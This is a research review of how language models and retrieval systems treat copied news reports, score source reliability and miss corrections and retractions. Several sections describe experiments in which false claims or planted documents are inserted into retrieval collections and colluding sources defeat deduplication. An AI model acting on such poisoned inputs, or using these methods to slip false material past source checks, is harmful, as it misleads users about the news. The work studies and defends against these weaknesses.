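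To check the detector, the researchers labelled 150 linked pairs of articles. In 52 pairs both outlets had used the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had bought the same syndicated article. Eight pairs reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. An assistant that looked only for agency credits would miss more than half of these genuine copies. The other 27 pairs were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. Removing that text eliminated nearly all the false matches and left the copying rate at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing its drafts and agreed with each other every time on whether one article depended on the other.

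### One report and three copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and gave them to four models. Each report had an invented outlet's name and one sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima." The model had to answer true or false. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

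| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. Seeing three copies of a report instead of one made the two small models much more likely to accept a claim. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted almost every claim when only one outlet reported it.

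These figures are not error rates, because the people were invented and no model could have known which claims were false. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. It can also be reasonable to believe three outlets that agree. Identical wording was weak evidence of copying here, since two reporters working separately might well write the same nine-word sentence about someone's birthplace. It would be much stronger evidence in a full article.

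The effect of copies was also less regular than it appears in the table. With ten copies, acceptance fell back to 0.44 for Llama 3.2 and 0.50 for phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0.85. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. But Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and in their experiment a second table from the same account was enough to change its preference. Their models chose between conflicting tables, while those in the other experiment judged a single claim, so the effect of repetition apparently depends on the task as well as the model.

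Acceptance of three identical copies fell when the researchers replaced the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News, from 0.90 to 0.55 for phi4 and from 0.76 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious. An assistant might react differently if one of these outlets contradicted an unknown one, but the experiment did not test this.

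Copies had less influence when a claim contradicted something the model had already learned. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% of such false claims after three copies. But it also accepted only 11% of legitimate updates to facts that had changed. That is a serious weakness in an assistant for current events, because much of the news is about facts that have changed.

### Telling the model that copies share a source

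The note in the table told the model that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. It barely affected the two small models. With the note, Flash accepted 79% of the claims when there were three copies and 20% when there were ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to overreact to the note. Three copies of one report should count as much as that report alone, but Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. The true-or-false format exaggerates the problem, however. When the researchers allowed the answer "Unsure", Pro called 11% of the false claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. With the note, it answered "Unsure" every time. The overreaction is therefore much smaller, a fall from 11% to zero instead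 of from 64%. The three-option format is the better guide because a real assistant can also express uncertainty.

However, a mistaken note can do harm. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.36. A false note that three copies were independent did not significantly increase any model's acceptance. With Pro, it would therefore have been easier to discredit a true story than to make a false one look well supported. A web page that wrongly traced Erfan Kouchari's authentic pictures of Niloofar Square to SalamPix could discredit them in this way.

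Even without an instruction, a table that listed each outlet beside the original source of its report lowered acceptance to 0.01 for Pro, 0.49 for Flash and 0.42 for Llama 3.2, but phi4 stayed at 0.88. Krishna and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5.5 on two further sets of medical papers by labelling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine the evidence by trial. The error fell from four out of five attempts to none in both sets, and the model still gave credit to an independent trial.

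In all these tests the experimenter knew where the reports came from, whereas a news assistant would have to work this out from incomplete credit lines.

### Showing one report from each chain

A developer can also remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a system that selects claims from a stream of news to train a small model. Another language model, the judge, approves or rejects each claim. The researchers inserted claims into real news articles, ran their copy detectors, and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. The table gives the share of claims the judge accepted.

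| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, exact or near-exact copies | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| False, copies reworded by AI | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| False, two colluding sources | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

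With phi4 as the judge, the share of accepted claims that were false fell from 27% to 6% in the test with exact copies, while acceptance of true claims fell by about two points. For Llama 3.2, acceptance of true claims fell by ten points, because repetition had also led it to accept many of them. The test with exact copies makes the method look better than it is, since the researchers had used the same detector to find those chains. In an earlier simulation with all four models, the method cut acceptance of copied lies by between 10 and 24 points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. Flash improved least, because removing copies can't help a model that accepts a claim on the first report.

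**Reworded copies** get past the basic detector because they share almost no five-word sequences with the original. It caught 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of the 600 articles that phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had rewritten. The gains in the second and third rows of the table come from an additional test, which asks how much new information a later article contains:

novelty = names, figures and quotations found only in the later article / all names, figures and quotations in the later article

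The test treats the later article as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It caught 91% of phi4's ordinary rewrites and 74% of those to which phi4 had added a few invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent articles about the same event.

But the test caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had reworked material from the same source. Journalists who start from an agency story usually add names and figures of their own, which make the article look independent even if its central claim comes from the agency. This is ordinary newsroom practice and probably a more common problem for an assistant than deliberate rewriting by AI.

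One missed copy can undo much of the benefit, because the judge then sees what look like two separate sources. If the test misses each copy independently with probability 0.09, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 0.61. In practice the misses were concentrated in certain articles, and at least one copy got through in only three of 20 sets of ten ordinary rewrites.

**Colluding sources** defeat the method because they agree on a false claim and write separate articles, leaving no copies to remove. A strict rule that accepts any claim reported by two chains does even worse. It accepted 99% of the colluding sources' false claims and rejected half of the true claims because only one chain had reported them. The Bogus Bylines operation could have exploited the same weakness.

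Both detectors read only text, so they could not have linked the outlets that used SalamPix's pictures. To link them, an assistant would need to compare the images or read the credit lines. Metales and colleagues recommend looking at agency credits, ownership, publication times and shared errors.

Assistants can also err by grouping too many reports together. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with six publicly available models. Splitting the same content into more records increased its effect on the models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, while wrongly merging separate records reduced their effect by 9 to 32 points. An assistant that merges separate reports can therefore lose about as much real evidence as it would add in false evidence by counting the same content more than once.

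### Newer models

The models in the two main studies are much less advanced than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the closest tests of newer models use different tasks. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models written scenarios in which two observers disagreed. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The study then swapped these records and measured how much more often the models sided with the observer who had the better record. A separate set of scenarios varied whether two reports came from one original observation or two.

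| Model | Effect of swapping the track records | Effect of one or two original observations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |

All five models could identify the observer with the better record at least 98% of the time. If nothing else separates the two reports, following that observer is the right choice under Bayes' rule. A source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7 on a question with two possible answers, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. Swapping the records should therefore reverse the choice every time, as it did with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.4 could also identify the better observer, but it hardly ever used that information to choose between the reports.

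The two OpenAI models had almost opposite profiles. The results also depended on the scenario. In another comparison, where two speakers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones, GPT-6 Sol's choice changed by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. A current assistant may therefore weigh sources differently from an older model, even one from the same company. Repetition may also be less of a problem in some newer models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a report to Qwen3.5-27B, its choice changed by only 2.0 points, compared with 58.7 when they replaced a second speaker's copy with a separate observation.

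In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, smaller models corrected for copied reports much less accurately than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, even though the researchers had told them how the reports depended on each other. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, treated three pure copies as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna's estimates mostly stayed too close to the prior probability. A news assistant that runs on a small model to save time or money may therefore double-count copied reports even if the company's best model does not.

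A better prompt can make some models give much more weight to a source's track record. At first, swapping the track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by only 1.0 point. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts about each source just before the question, the effect rose to 25.6 points. It reached 64.4 points when they put the same facts in a structured list and added a rule for weighing them. Qwen3.6-27B responded similarly, but the records still did not affect the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's choices. To use this method, a news assistant would need a track record for each source, which ordinary search results do not include.

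## Experiments on retrieval systems that score their sources

Researchers have added source ratings to retrieval systems in several ways, from a fixed score for each type of source to a grade for every company and program that handled a claim. Most of these methods work well against sources that are usually wrong, but they offer much less protection when a trusted outlet publishes fabricated material.

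### A fixed score for each type of source

Many retrieval systems rank pages by similarity, a number that measures how closely a page's text matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this number by a reliability score:

ranking score = similarity × reliability of the source type

The scores were chosen by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. An AI-generated page must therefore be 2.5 times as similar to the query as an established news article to rank equally with it.

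The test collection had 120 health documents, including ten with false medical claims that the researchers had planted. Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was false. The share of planted documents in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%. On two questions it doubled from 20% to 40%, apparently because the new scores had moved some harmless low-rated documents below the planted ones.

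The planted documents all had low-scoring labels, which made the test easier. When the researchers gave some of them higher-scoring labels, the method was worse at keeping them out. A forger can get a genuine higher-scoring label by placing an article in a real newspaper. The column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" in the Port St. Joe Star would have received the full 0.75.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

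Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, replaced the hand-picked scores with estimates that need no human fact-checking. Their paper appeared in 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The method has four steps:

1. A language model answers a set of questions separately for each source, using only that source's documents. If they contain nothing useful, it replies "I don't know".
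2. The sources vote on each question, with equal weights.
3. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that agreed with the winning ones, leaving out the questions it could not answer.
4. The system converts these reliabilities into voting weights, holds the vote again, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

The weights come from a simple formula, in which N is the number of sources:

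weight = N × estimated reliability − 1

With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time has a weight of −0.1. When a user asks a question, the system checks the sources from most to least reliable, stops once it has found four with a relevant answer, and takes a weighted vote among them.

In one test, good sources were right 90% of the time and bad sources 10% of the time, and each source had documents on 60% of the questions. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B correctly answered questions from a standard collection of real search queries.

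| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With seven bad sources out of nine, the system still did as well as if it had been given the true reliabilities. It could pick out the two good sources because the bad ones rarely agreed with each other. Each bad source gave a false answer picked at random from nine options, while the good sources kept giving the same true answer.

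Copying would probably have reversed this result. If all seven bad sources had taken their false answers from one supplier, they would have won most of the opening votes. The system would then have rated them reliable and the two good sources unreliable, and each further round would have confirmed the mistake. Dong and colleagues' older method also alternates between judging answers and judging sources but, unlike this one, it tests for copying.

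Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news by checking their claims against the top 20 results from Google News. The estimates for the politicians were 0.175 and 0.539, compared with true values of 0.165 and 0.606. The estimate for the X account was 0.660, compared with a true value of 0.738. The system judged about 94% of the politicians' individual claims correctly but only 80% of the X account's posts. Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of other reports on recent events. An assistant would face the same shortage in the first hours after a strike.

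The researchers acknowledge that a reliable source can suddenly spread falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account. Because the system estimates reliability in advance, it would keep rating that source as reliable until the next update. An update for 1,000 sources took about 15 hours on one graphics processor, though several processors could share the work.

### Passing trust between documents

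An outlet's overall reliability can't separate its one false article from its sound ones. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore gave each document its own trust score, τ, between 0 and 1. Their system links documents that support or contradict each other, and also links all documents from the same source as if they supported each other. It then looks for the scores that make this total as small as possible:

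sum over supporting pairs of w(τᵢ − τⱼ)²
+ sum over contradicting pairs of w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)²
+ sum over documents with user feedback of (τᵢ − y)²

Here w is the system's confidence in a link, and y is 0.9 for a document that users found reliable and 0.1 for one they found unreliable. As a result, two documents that support each other get similar scores, while the scores of two that contradict each other add up to about 1. A user's verdict on one document can therefore affect the scores of others that nobody has checked.

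The system ranks pages by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity. It also shows the language model the scores, labelled "high" at 0.7 or above and "low" at 0.3 or below, and tells it to discount documents with low trust.

Li and Chen took 300 questions from each of three collections, planted contradictory documents for half of them, and simulated feedback on 30% of all documents. The share of factual documents in the top five results rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the collection and the search method. Stronger models benefited as much as weaker ones. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 53% to 85% on one collection and from 30% to 49% on another. The method still helped when 40% of the feedback was wrong.

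The links between documents from the same source made the test easier than it would be with real news. In two of the three collections, the researchers had assigned the factual documents to one set of invented sources and the planted documents to another. Every source was therefore either entirely factual or entirely false, so feedback on one document showed whether all the others from that source were factual. On these two collections, 92% of the top five documents were factual with the source links and 79% without them. When the feedback was used but not spread to other documents, 62% were factual.

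The other links came from a small program that compares texts, and it missed most of the contradictions. On one collection it found 18% of them, and 65% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. Li and Chen also tested their system on 100 questions on which real web pages disagreed. It answered 59% correctly, compared with 48% for ordinary retrieval and 56% for the best rival, though a three-question lead over that rival is too small to mean much.

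### Scoring single statements

*ReliableRAG* goes a level deeper and scores single statements. This suits contaminated articles, in which the main event is often real and only some details are false. A language model first breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". Another model rates the credibility of each statement from 0 to 10. The system then combines this rating with the statement's similarity to the question:

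reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

The method is designed for questions that require several facts. One test question asked which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use under a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. A planted document falsely named Mickey Mouse. The system first picked a statement about Harris's deal for Donald Duck, added it to the question and searched again. It then found a statement giving the year Donald Duck was created and stopped. At each step a model chooses which statement to add, and the system multiplies the probabilities of these choices to decide which chains of statements to keep.

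On one collection of such questions, a single planted document cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy with ordinary retrieval from 49.9% to 19.3%. The best version of *ReliableRAG* raised it to 55.1% when the researchers supplied the correct credibility scores, but only to 40.3% when a model had to estimate them. That model, GLM-4-Flash, ranked a Wikipedia document above a planted one about 86% of the time. For single statements, it did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower figure is partly because some statements in the planted documents were true.

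The researchers told the rating model to rely on its internal knowledge. That can work for claims about Donald Duck, because many documents in a model's training data mention him. But for a report of a missile strike this morning, the model can judge only whether the report sounds plausible.

### Training a model to abstain

In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself. They sorted training questions by whether the model knew the answer without searching and whether the retrieved passages contained it. They trained the model to answer if either was true and to say "I don't know" if neither was. When neither was true, the training discouraged even correct answers, because they would have been lucky guesses.

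The training put extra weight on questions where the model's memory and the retrieved passages seemed to disagree. To measure this, the researchers added one component that saw only the question and another that also saw the passages. Each divided its belief between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain", with the three parts adding up to 1. The conflict between them is:

conflict = memory supported × passages unsupported + memory unsupported × passages supported

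For example, if the component with the passages gives 0.8 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", while the one without them gives 0.1 and 0.7, the conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.57. If the component without passages gives only 0.1 to each and leaves the rest as uncertainty, the conflict falls to 0.09. This is probably usual for breaking news, since the model's training data doesn't cover the event.

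Shin and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards answering and abstaining at the right times. Their method scored 0.545 with Qwen3 8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for the best competing method. The trained Llama model abstained on 76% of the questions it had no basis for answering. However, about half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered, which would frustrate people who use it for news.

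The researchers also built a test from Wikipedia's lists of events between 2010 and 2025, using the news articles cited there and versions in which they had changed key names and other details. The new method roughly doubled the best rival's score for answering, because the rival had learned to abstain far too often on unfamiliar events. The altered articles resemble contaminated news more closely than most planted documents do. But the method ignores who published an article, so the test can't show how a model would treat a false report from a trusted outlet.

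### Grading every link in the chain

Raja's system, which borrows from hadith scholarship, rates a claim by the weakest link in its chain of transmission. The chain includes the assistant's own software, such as a program that extracts text or a model that summarises it. If any link is missing from the record, the system treats the whole chain as weak. It grades each link by subject, so a news agency could have a high grade for sport and a low one for war. A new version of a model starts without a grade.

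The system also checks the claim against what it already holds, and combines the two results to decide what to do.

| Chain | Claim fits existing knowledge | Claim contradicts it | Claim can't be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, every link reliable | Use | Send to a human reviewer | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, but a link is ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
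| A link is weak or missing | Hold and look for another chain | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| A link is known to be bad | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A second chain can raise a claim's grade only if the two chains share no links and at least one meets a minimum standard.

Because of this caution, the system uses very few claims. In the test on physics textbooks, it never released more than 4.8% of the claims, because the program that checked content could not verify most ordinary prose. Raja therefore could not compare its accuracy fairly with that of a simpler system. A news assistant would probably have the same problem, since much of the news is about things nobody has yet confirmed.

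An earlier prototype found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks, and in every case both statements were true in their own setting. For example, the formula for a photon's momentum differs from the one for a slow-moving object. Two news reports can likewise give different death tolls because one is six hours older. Li and Chen's formula would push the two reports' scores towards a total of 1, so at least one sound report would lose trust.

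### One false item in six outlets

These experiments used small document collections, mostly with falsehoods that language models had written for the purpose. The health collection had 120 documents, and Li and Chen's three main collections had 805 to 1,037 each. Most of the unreliable sources were unreliable throughout. Hwang and colleagues tested sources with a range of reliabilities, but those sources made their mistakes independently. None of the experiments tested an excellent source that makes one mistake which other sources then copy.

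The formulas still indicate what would happen in such a case, though this is an analysis and not a reported result. Suppose an excellent broadcaster publishes SalamPix's picture of the Tehran street with a report that a missile hit it, and five other outlets copy the item. A small fact-checking site sends someone to the street, who finds no damage. All seven pages match the user's question equally well.

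| Method | Effect on the false item | What it would need to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score by source type | Raises it: the six news pages score 0.75 and, if the site counts as a blog, it scores 0.50, so false pages fill the top five places | A score for the item or its supplier |
| Cross-checking and voting | Raises it: the site loses by six votes to one, or has no vote if four of the outlets rank above it | A test for copying and a record of the site's past accuracy |
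| Trust passed between documents | Raises it at first, then lowers it after one correct piece of feedback | Early feedback, and links based on the supplier |
| Scores for single statements | Probably raises it a little, because a strike is plausible | Evidence newer than the model's training data |
| Training to abstain | Probably little change: the passages seem to contain an answer, so the model gives it | Training examples in which several passages share a false origin |
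| Graded chains | Lowers it: SalamPix has no grade, so the system holds the item for review | Complete credit lines and grades for small suppliers |

Removing the copies before the vote would leave one vote on each side, but the broadcaster would still win if it had the better record. The system would reach the right answer only if it also took into account that the fact-checking site had visited the street and the broadcaster had not.

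Li and Chen's method can score false pages above the site that corrects them. Suppose the seven pages are the whole collection and every link has full weight. Before anyone gives feedback, the system sets each page's starting score by subtracting its contradicting links from its supporting links and scaling the result to between 0.3 and 0.7. Each false page has five supporting links and one contradicting link, so it starts at 0.7. The fact-checking site has six contradicting links and starts at 0.3. These scores already satisfy the formula, because the false pages all have the same score and each one's score adds up to 1 with the site's. The system therefore keeps the scores, labels the fake "high" and the correction "low", and instructs the model to discount the correction.

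If one user correctly reports one of the copies as false, this reverses. The best solution then assigns 0.1 to all six false pages and 0.9 to the fact-checking site. No other method here spreads a correction to every copy so quickly. A kill notice could serve as the feedback, provided the system treats it as a report that the item is false.

But the links between documents from the same source can undo this benefit. Suppose users have correctly rated ten of the broadcaster's items, nine sound and one false. If every pair is linked at full weight and there are no other links, the formula gives the sound items a score of 0.83 and the false one 0.75. The false item would still be labelled "high" even though users had rated it false. An assistant should avoid letting an outlet's good reputation raise the score of its false items in this way.

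Linking items by supplier would work better, because one proven fake would lower the scores of SalamPix's other pictures but not those of the broadcaster's own reporting. This requires the same credit lines that Raja's system does.

The methods that score whole sources react too broadly or too weakly once the fake is exposed. An optional rule from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon lowers the score of a source type when the system retrieves a document known to be false. One such document would lower established news from 0.75 to 0.725, so every newspaper would lose some trust because of one broadcaster's mistake. With cross-checking over 200 questions, one extra error would lower the broadcaster's own reliability by at least half a percentage point, and usually not by much more. That is a fair adjustment to the broadcaster's record, but the false item would keep almost all of its weight.

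Raja's system is the only one likely to hold back the fake before anyone has exposed it. But if it had already graded SalamPix and every other company in the supply chain as reliable, it would have used the item with a caveat until the fact-checking site's report arrived. It could also hold back Erfan Kouchari's authentic pictures of Niloofar Square if any company in their chain had no grade. An assistant could reduce this problem by telling the user about any item it holds back and explaining why the item is unconfirmed.

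### A trusted collection or the open web

An assistant could avoid much of this scoring by searching only a curated collection of trusted sources, but those sources may have nothing on the user's question. Hwang and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off with GPT-4o-mini. They compared a system that always consulted the four most reliable sources with one that went through sources in order of reliability until it found four with something relevant.

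| Sources available | Four most reliable | Four most reliable with relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.8% correct | 59.7% correct |
| 10 | 66.3% correct | 72.7% correct |
| 1,000 | 68.9% correct | 76.8% correct |

The accuracy lost by using a fixed group of sources grew as more sources became available outside it. Consulting all 1,000 sources raised accuracy only slightly further, to 78.0%, but took 1,000 model calls per question instead of about nine. A system can therefore consult only a few sources without losing much accuracy, as long as it chooses them afresh for each question.

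In the Tehran example, a curated collection would almost certainly include the excellent broadcaster, but perhaps not the small fact-checking site. Without that site, the assistant would see the fake and several copies of it, but not the one report from someone who had gone to the street. For a disputed claim in a crisis, the assistant would be safer starting with the trusted collection and then searching the open web for anyone who has checked the claim independently.

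## Measurements of how far corrections and retractions travel

When a news agency withdraws a picture, the withdrawal has to reach the pages an assistant reads before it can change an answer. The agency has to notify its clients, their editors have to update their web pages, and any sites that copied those pages have to update their copies. A search engine then has to fetch the changed page and return a snippet that mentions the change. A model that answers without searching can miss the withdrawal because its training data may contain only the original report.

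| Step | What can stop the withdrawal | Signal a program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | A client overlooks or ignores it | The agency's status code |
| The outlet's page | The outlet deletes or edits the page without explanation | A correction note with a date |
| Copies on other sites | Nobody tells those sites | A shared credit line or byline |
| Search index and stored copies | The search engine has not fetched the page again | The date of the stored copy |
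| Snippet | The note lies outside the quoted text | A warning in the headline |
| The model's memory | The training data has only the original | None, so the model has to search |

### Signals in agency feeds and web pages

News agencies have the clearest signals. Many send their items in formats maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The current format's list of status codes, *Publishing Status (G2)*, lets an agency mark an item as usable, withheld or cancelled. Under the list for an older format, *Status (NewsML 1)*, a publisher that has already used a cancelled item "must take immediate action to withdraw or retract it, as may be legally necessary".

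The withdrawal code does not include a reason. When KNA, a German Catholic news agency, withdraws a report, it adds a long and a short warning note to the code. It has a separate signal for corrections.

A client's system also has to match the cancellation to the right item. IPTC explains in its guide to managing news that an agency must be able to identify an item uniquely to change it later. An item that arrives without a status code counts as usable, according to IPTC's *How to create a NewsML-G2 Text NewsItem*. That default is sensible for new items, but a newsroom that saved a picture in its own archive and missed the cancellation would see no sign that the picture had been cancelled.

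Readers and the assistants that read for them usually don't see these codes. *Revision Management*, guidance from the press release distributor Business Wire, allows the old headline to stay in the list on a client's website after a kill, but the link should lead to an error message or an explanation. An assistant can use an explanation as evidence, but it can't distinguish an error message from a broken link.

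Some correction notices stay attached to the corrected item. AFP's *CORRECTION / GERMANY-POLITICS-VOTE-BSW* (2025), a photo caption on the Getty Images website, begins with the word "CORRECTION", and AFP explains there that it had named the wrong party for a German politician. An assistant that opened the page would learn what had changed, but a newspaper that wrote its own caption for the photo would probably omit the notice.

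Ordinary web pages can carry similar signals through Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages. Its *correction* property holds the text of a correction and its date. The documentation's example corrects a New York Times article about the 2018 Oscar nominations that credited Denzel Washington with eight nominations instead of nine. Schema.org still lists the property as new. A related property, *correctionsPolicy*, appeared on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains in Google's index in May 2026, but it only describes how an outlet handles errors in general, so an assistant can't use it to find out whether a particular article has changed.

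A modification date is more common, but it doesn't show whether an editor fixed a comma or removed the main claim. Full Fact's *Describing corrections, retractions and fact checking interventions* recommends that fact-checkers record the date along with the correction notice, which may appear in the article or on a separate page.

IPTC's *Spiegel Online (German)* covers the metadata in 20 images from Der Spiegel's website. Seventeen had a credit line in the file, and none had any of the fields that record the use of AI. The sample is small, but it suggests that an assistant would be more likely to find other pictures from a discredited supplier than a label that says a picture is synthetic.

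### What newsrooms did

The SalamPix withdrawal spread quickly once ANP acted. Two days after Dutch media reported that ANP had removed about 1,000 pictures, RTL told its readers it had used some of them, according to Baig and Kietzmann. The German agencies dpa Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp blocked SalamPix after ANP did, according to The Decoder, and some agencies sent their clients kill notices. Kaptur explains that German outlets then had a legal duty to remove the pictures quickly.

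RTL published an explanation that identified each picture it had removed and gave the reason. Deutsche Welle removed every SalamPix picture and put a statement under each article it had changed. An assistant could use RTL's explanation to recognise the same pictures elsewhere, but Deutsche Welle's statements help only if the assistant opens the right article and reads to the end. If an outlet had replaced a picture without saying so, any sentence that relied on that picture would have remained, with no sign that the evidence had been removed.

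ANP's figure covers only the pictures it withdrew, so it doesn't show how many pages still had a SalamPix picture a week or a month later. Paul Melcher argues in Kaptur's article that the photo industry did its job by correcting the record after publication, though he concedes that this is a weaker guarantee than people would like. It is weaker still for someone who asked an assistant about the Tehran street in February and never asked again, because they may never see the correction.

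Only some outlets took down their articles from the Bogus Bylines operation. The Port St. Joe Star, Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos all did. But the Star's column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", headlined "The cost of American power in the Iran war", also seems to have run in another Florida paper, the Apalachicola Times, where it was still live when Tobitt updated Press Gazette's list in mid-October. After the Star removed its copy, an assistant searching for the headline could still have found the other one, with no warning attached.

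When an outlet deletes an article without a notice, an assistant can't tell whether the outlet withdrew it, moved it or let the page lapse. The remaining copies may also rank higher once the original is gone. The Mississippi Free Press handled its fake columnist better. According to Press Gazette (2026), it kept the page live and replaced the text with an editor's note.

The journal *Science*, which also publishes news, did the same in September 2026 after an impostor posing as the freelance journalist Caroline Williams sold it an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain. According to the note, the editors removed the story because of the impersonation, two quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories, and nobody had so far found a specific error. An assistant could conclude from this that the byline was false and the quotations suspect, but that the research described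 might well be sound.

The note came three months after publication. *Science* discovered the fraud only when its staff saw warnings that the real Williams had posted online. During those three months, an assistant that checked the page every day would have found nothing wrong. Rechecking a page helps only after the publisher or somebody else has noticed the problem.

News of a fraud also has to reach other newsrooms, and often someone has to contact them directly. An apparently AI-generated writer called Daniel Robson placed more than two dozen articles in Canadian outlets. Les Perreaux, who edits Policy Options, had accepted an article from him partly because other Canadian publications had already printed Robson's work. Perreaux called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Doubts about Robson did not spread in the same way. The Montreal Gazette,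 the Ottawa Citizen and several others removed his articles after Türkiye Today, which had received a suspicious pitch from him, contacted them.

Partial corrections are harder to detect than removals. The Danish newspaper Berlingske cut a seven-paragraph section from an article and corrected two quotations after AI had invented or distorted the material. The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. When an outlet corrects a quotation like that, the headline, the URL and most of the text stay the same, so the search snippet may not change.

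False text may spread to other pages before the original article is corrected. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* reports that the Economic Times published an invented quotation attributed to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, and that search engines indexed the article and helped it spread. Correcting the original article does not change pages that copied the quotation without a link.

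### Retracted papers and corrected laws

These cases show where withdrawals stop spreading, but not how often this happens. It is easier to measure in science because the Retraction Watch database lists retracted papers, and researchers can search for each one elsewhere.

Both search engines and language models draw on Wikipedia. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. The citations that needed repair went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors had added most of these before the retraction, so they could only have fixed them by coming back later.

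A program called RetractionBot flags retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists. Editors repaired flagged citations sooner, but were slower to repair citations of papers that other researchers cited often. These are associations, so the bot may not fully explain the faster repairs. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if an editor had removed it or added a visible warning to the main text. An assistant that reads the reference list might therefore notice the bot's flag years before a typical reader would see a warning in the text.

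Corrections and retractions also often fail to reach AI training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, matched 38,422 retracted papers against peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. About 12,200 were in it, and for 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia also examined official corrections to European Union laws. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 corrected passages (95.5%) still had the original error. For example, the French text of a directive on working time for drivers said employers must keep records for at least one year, when the correct period is two years.

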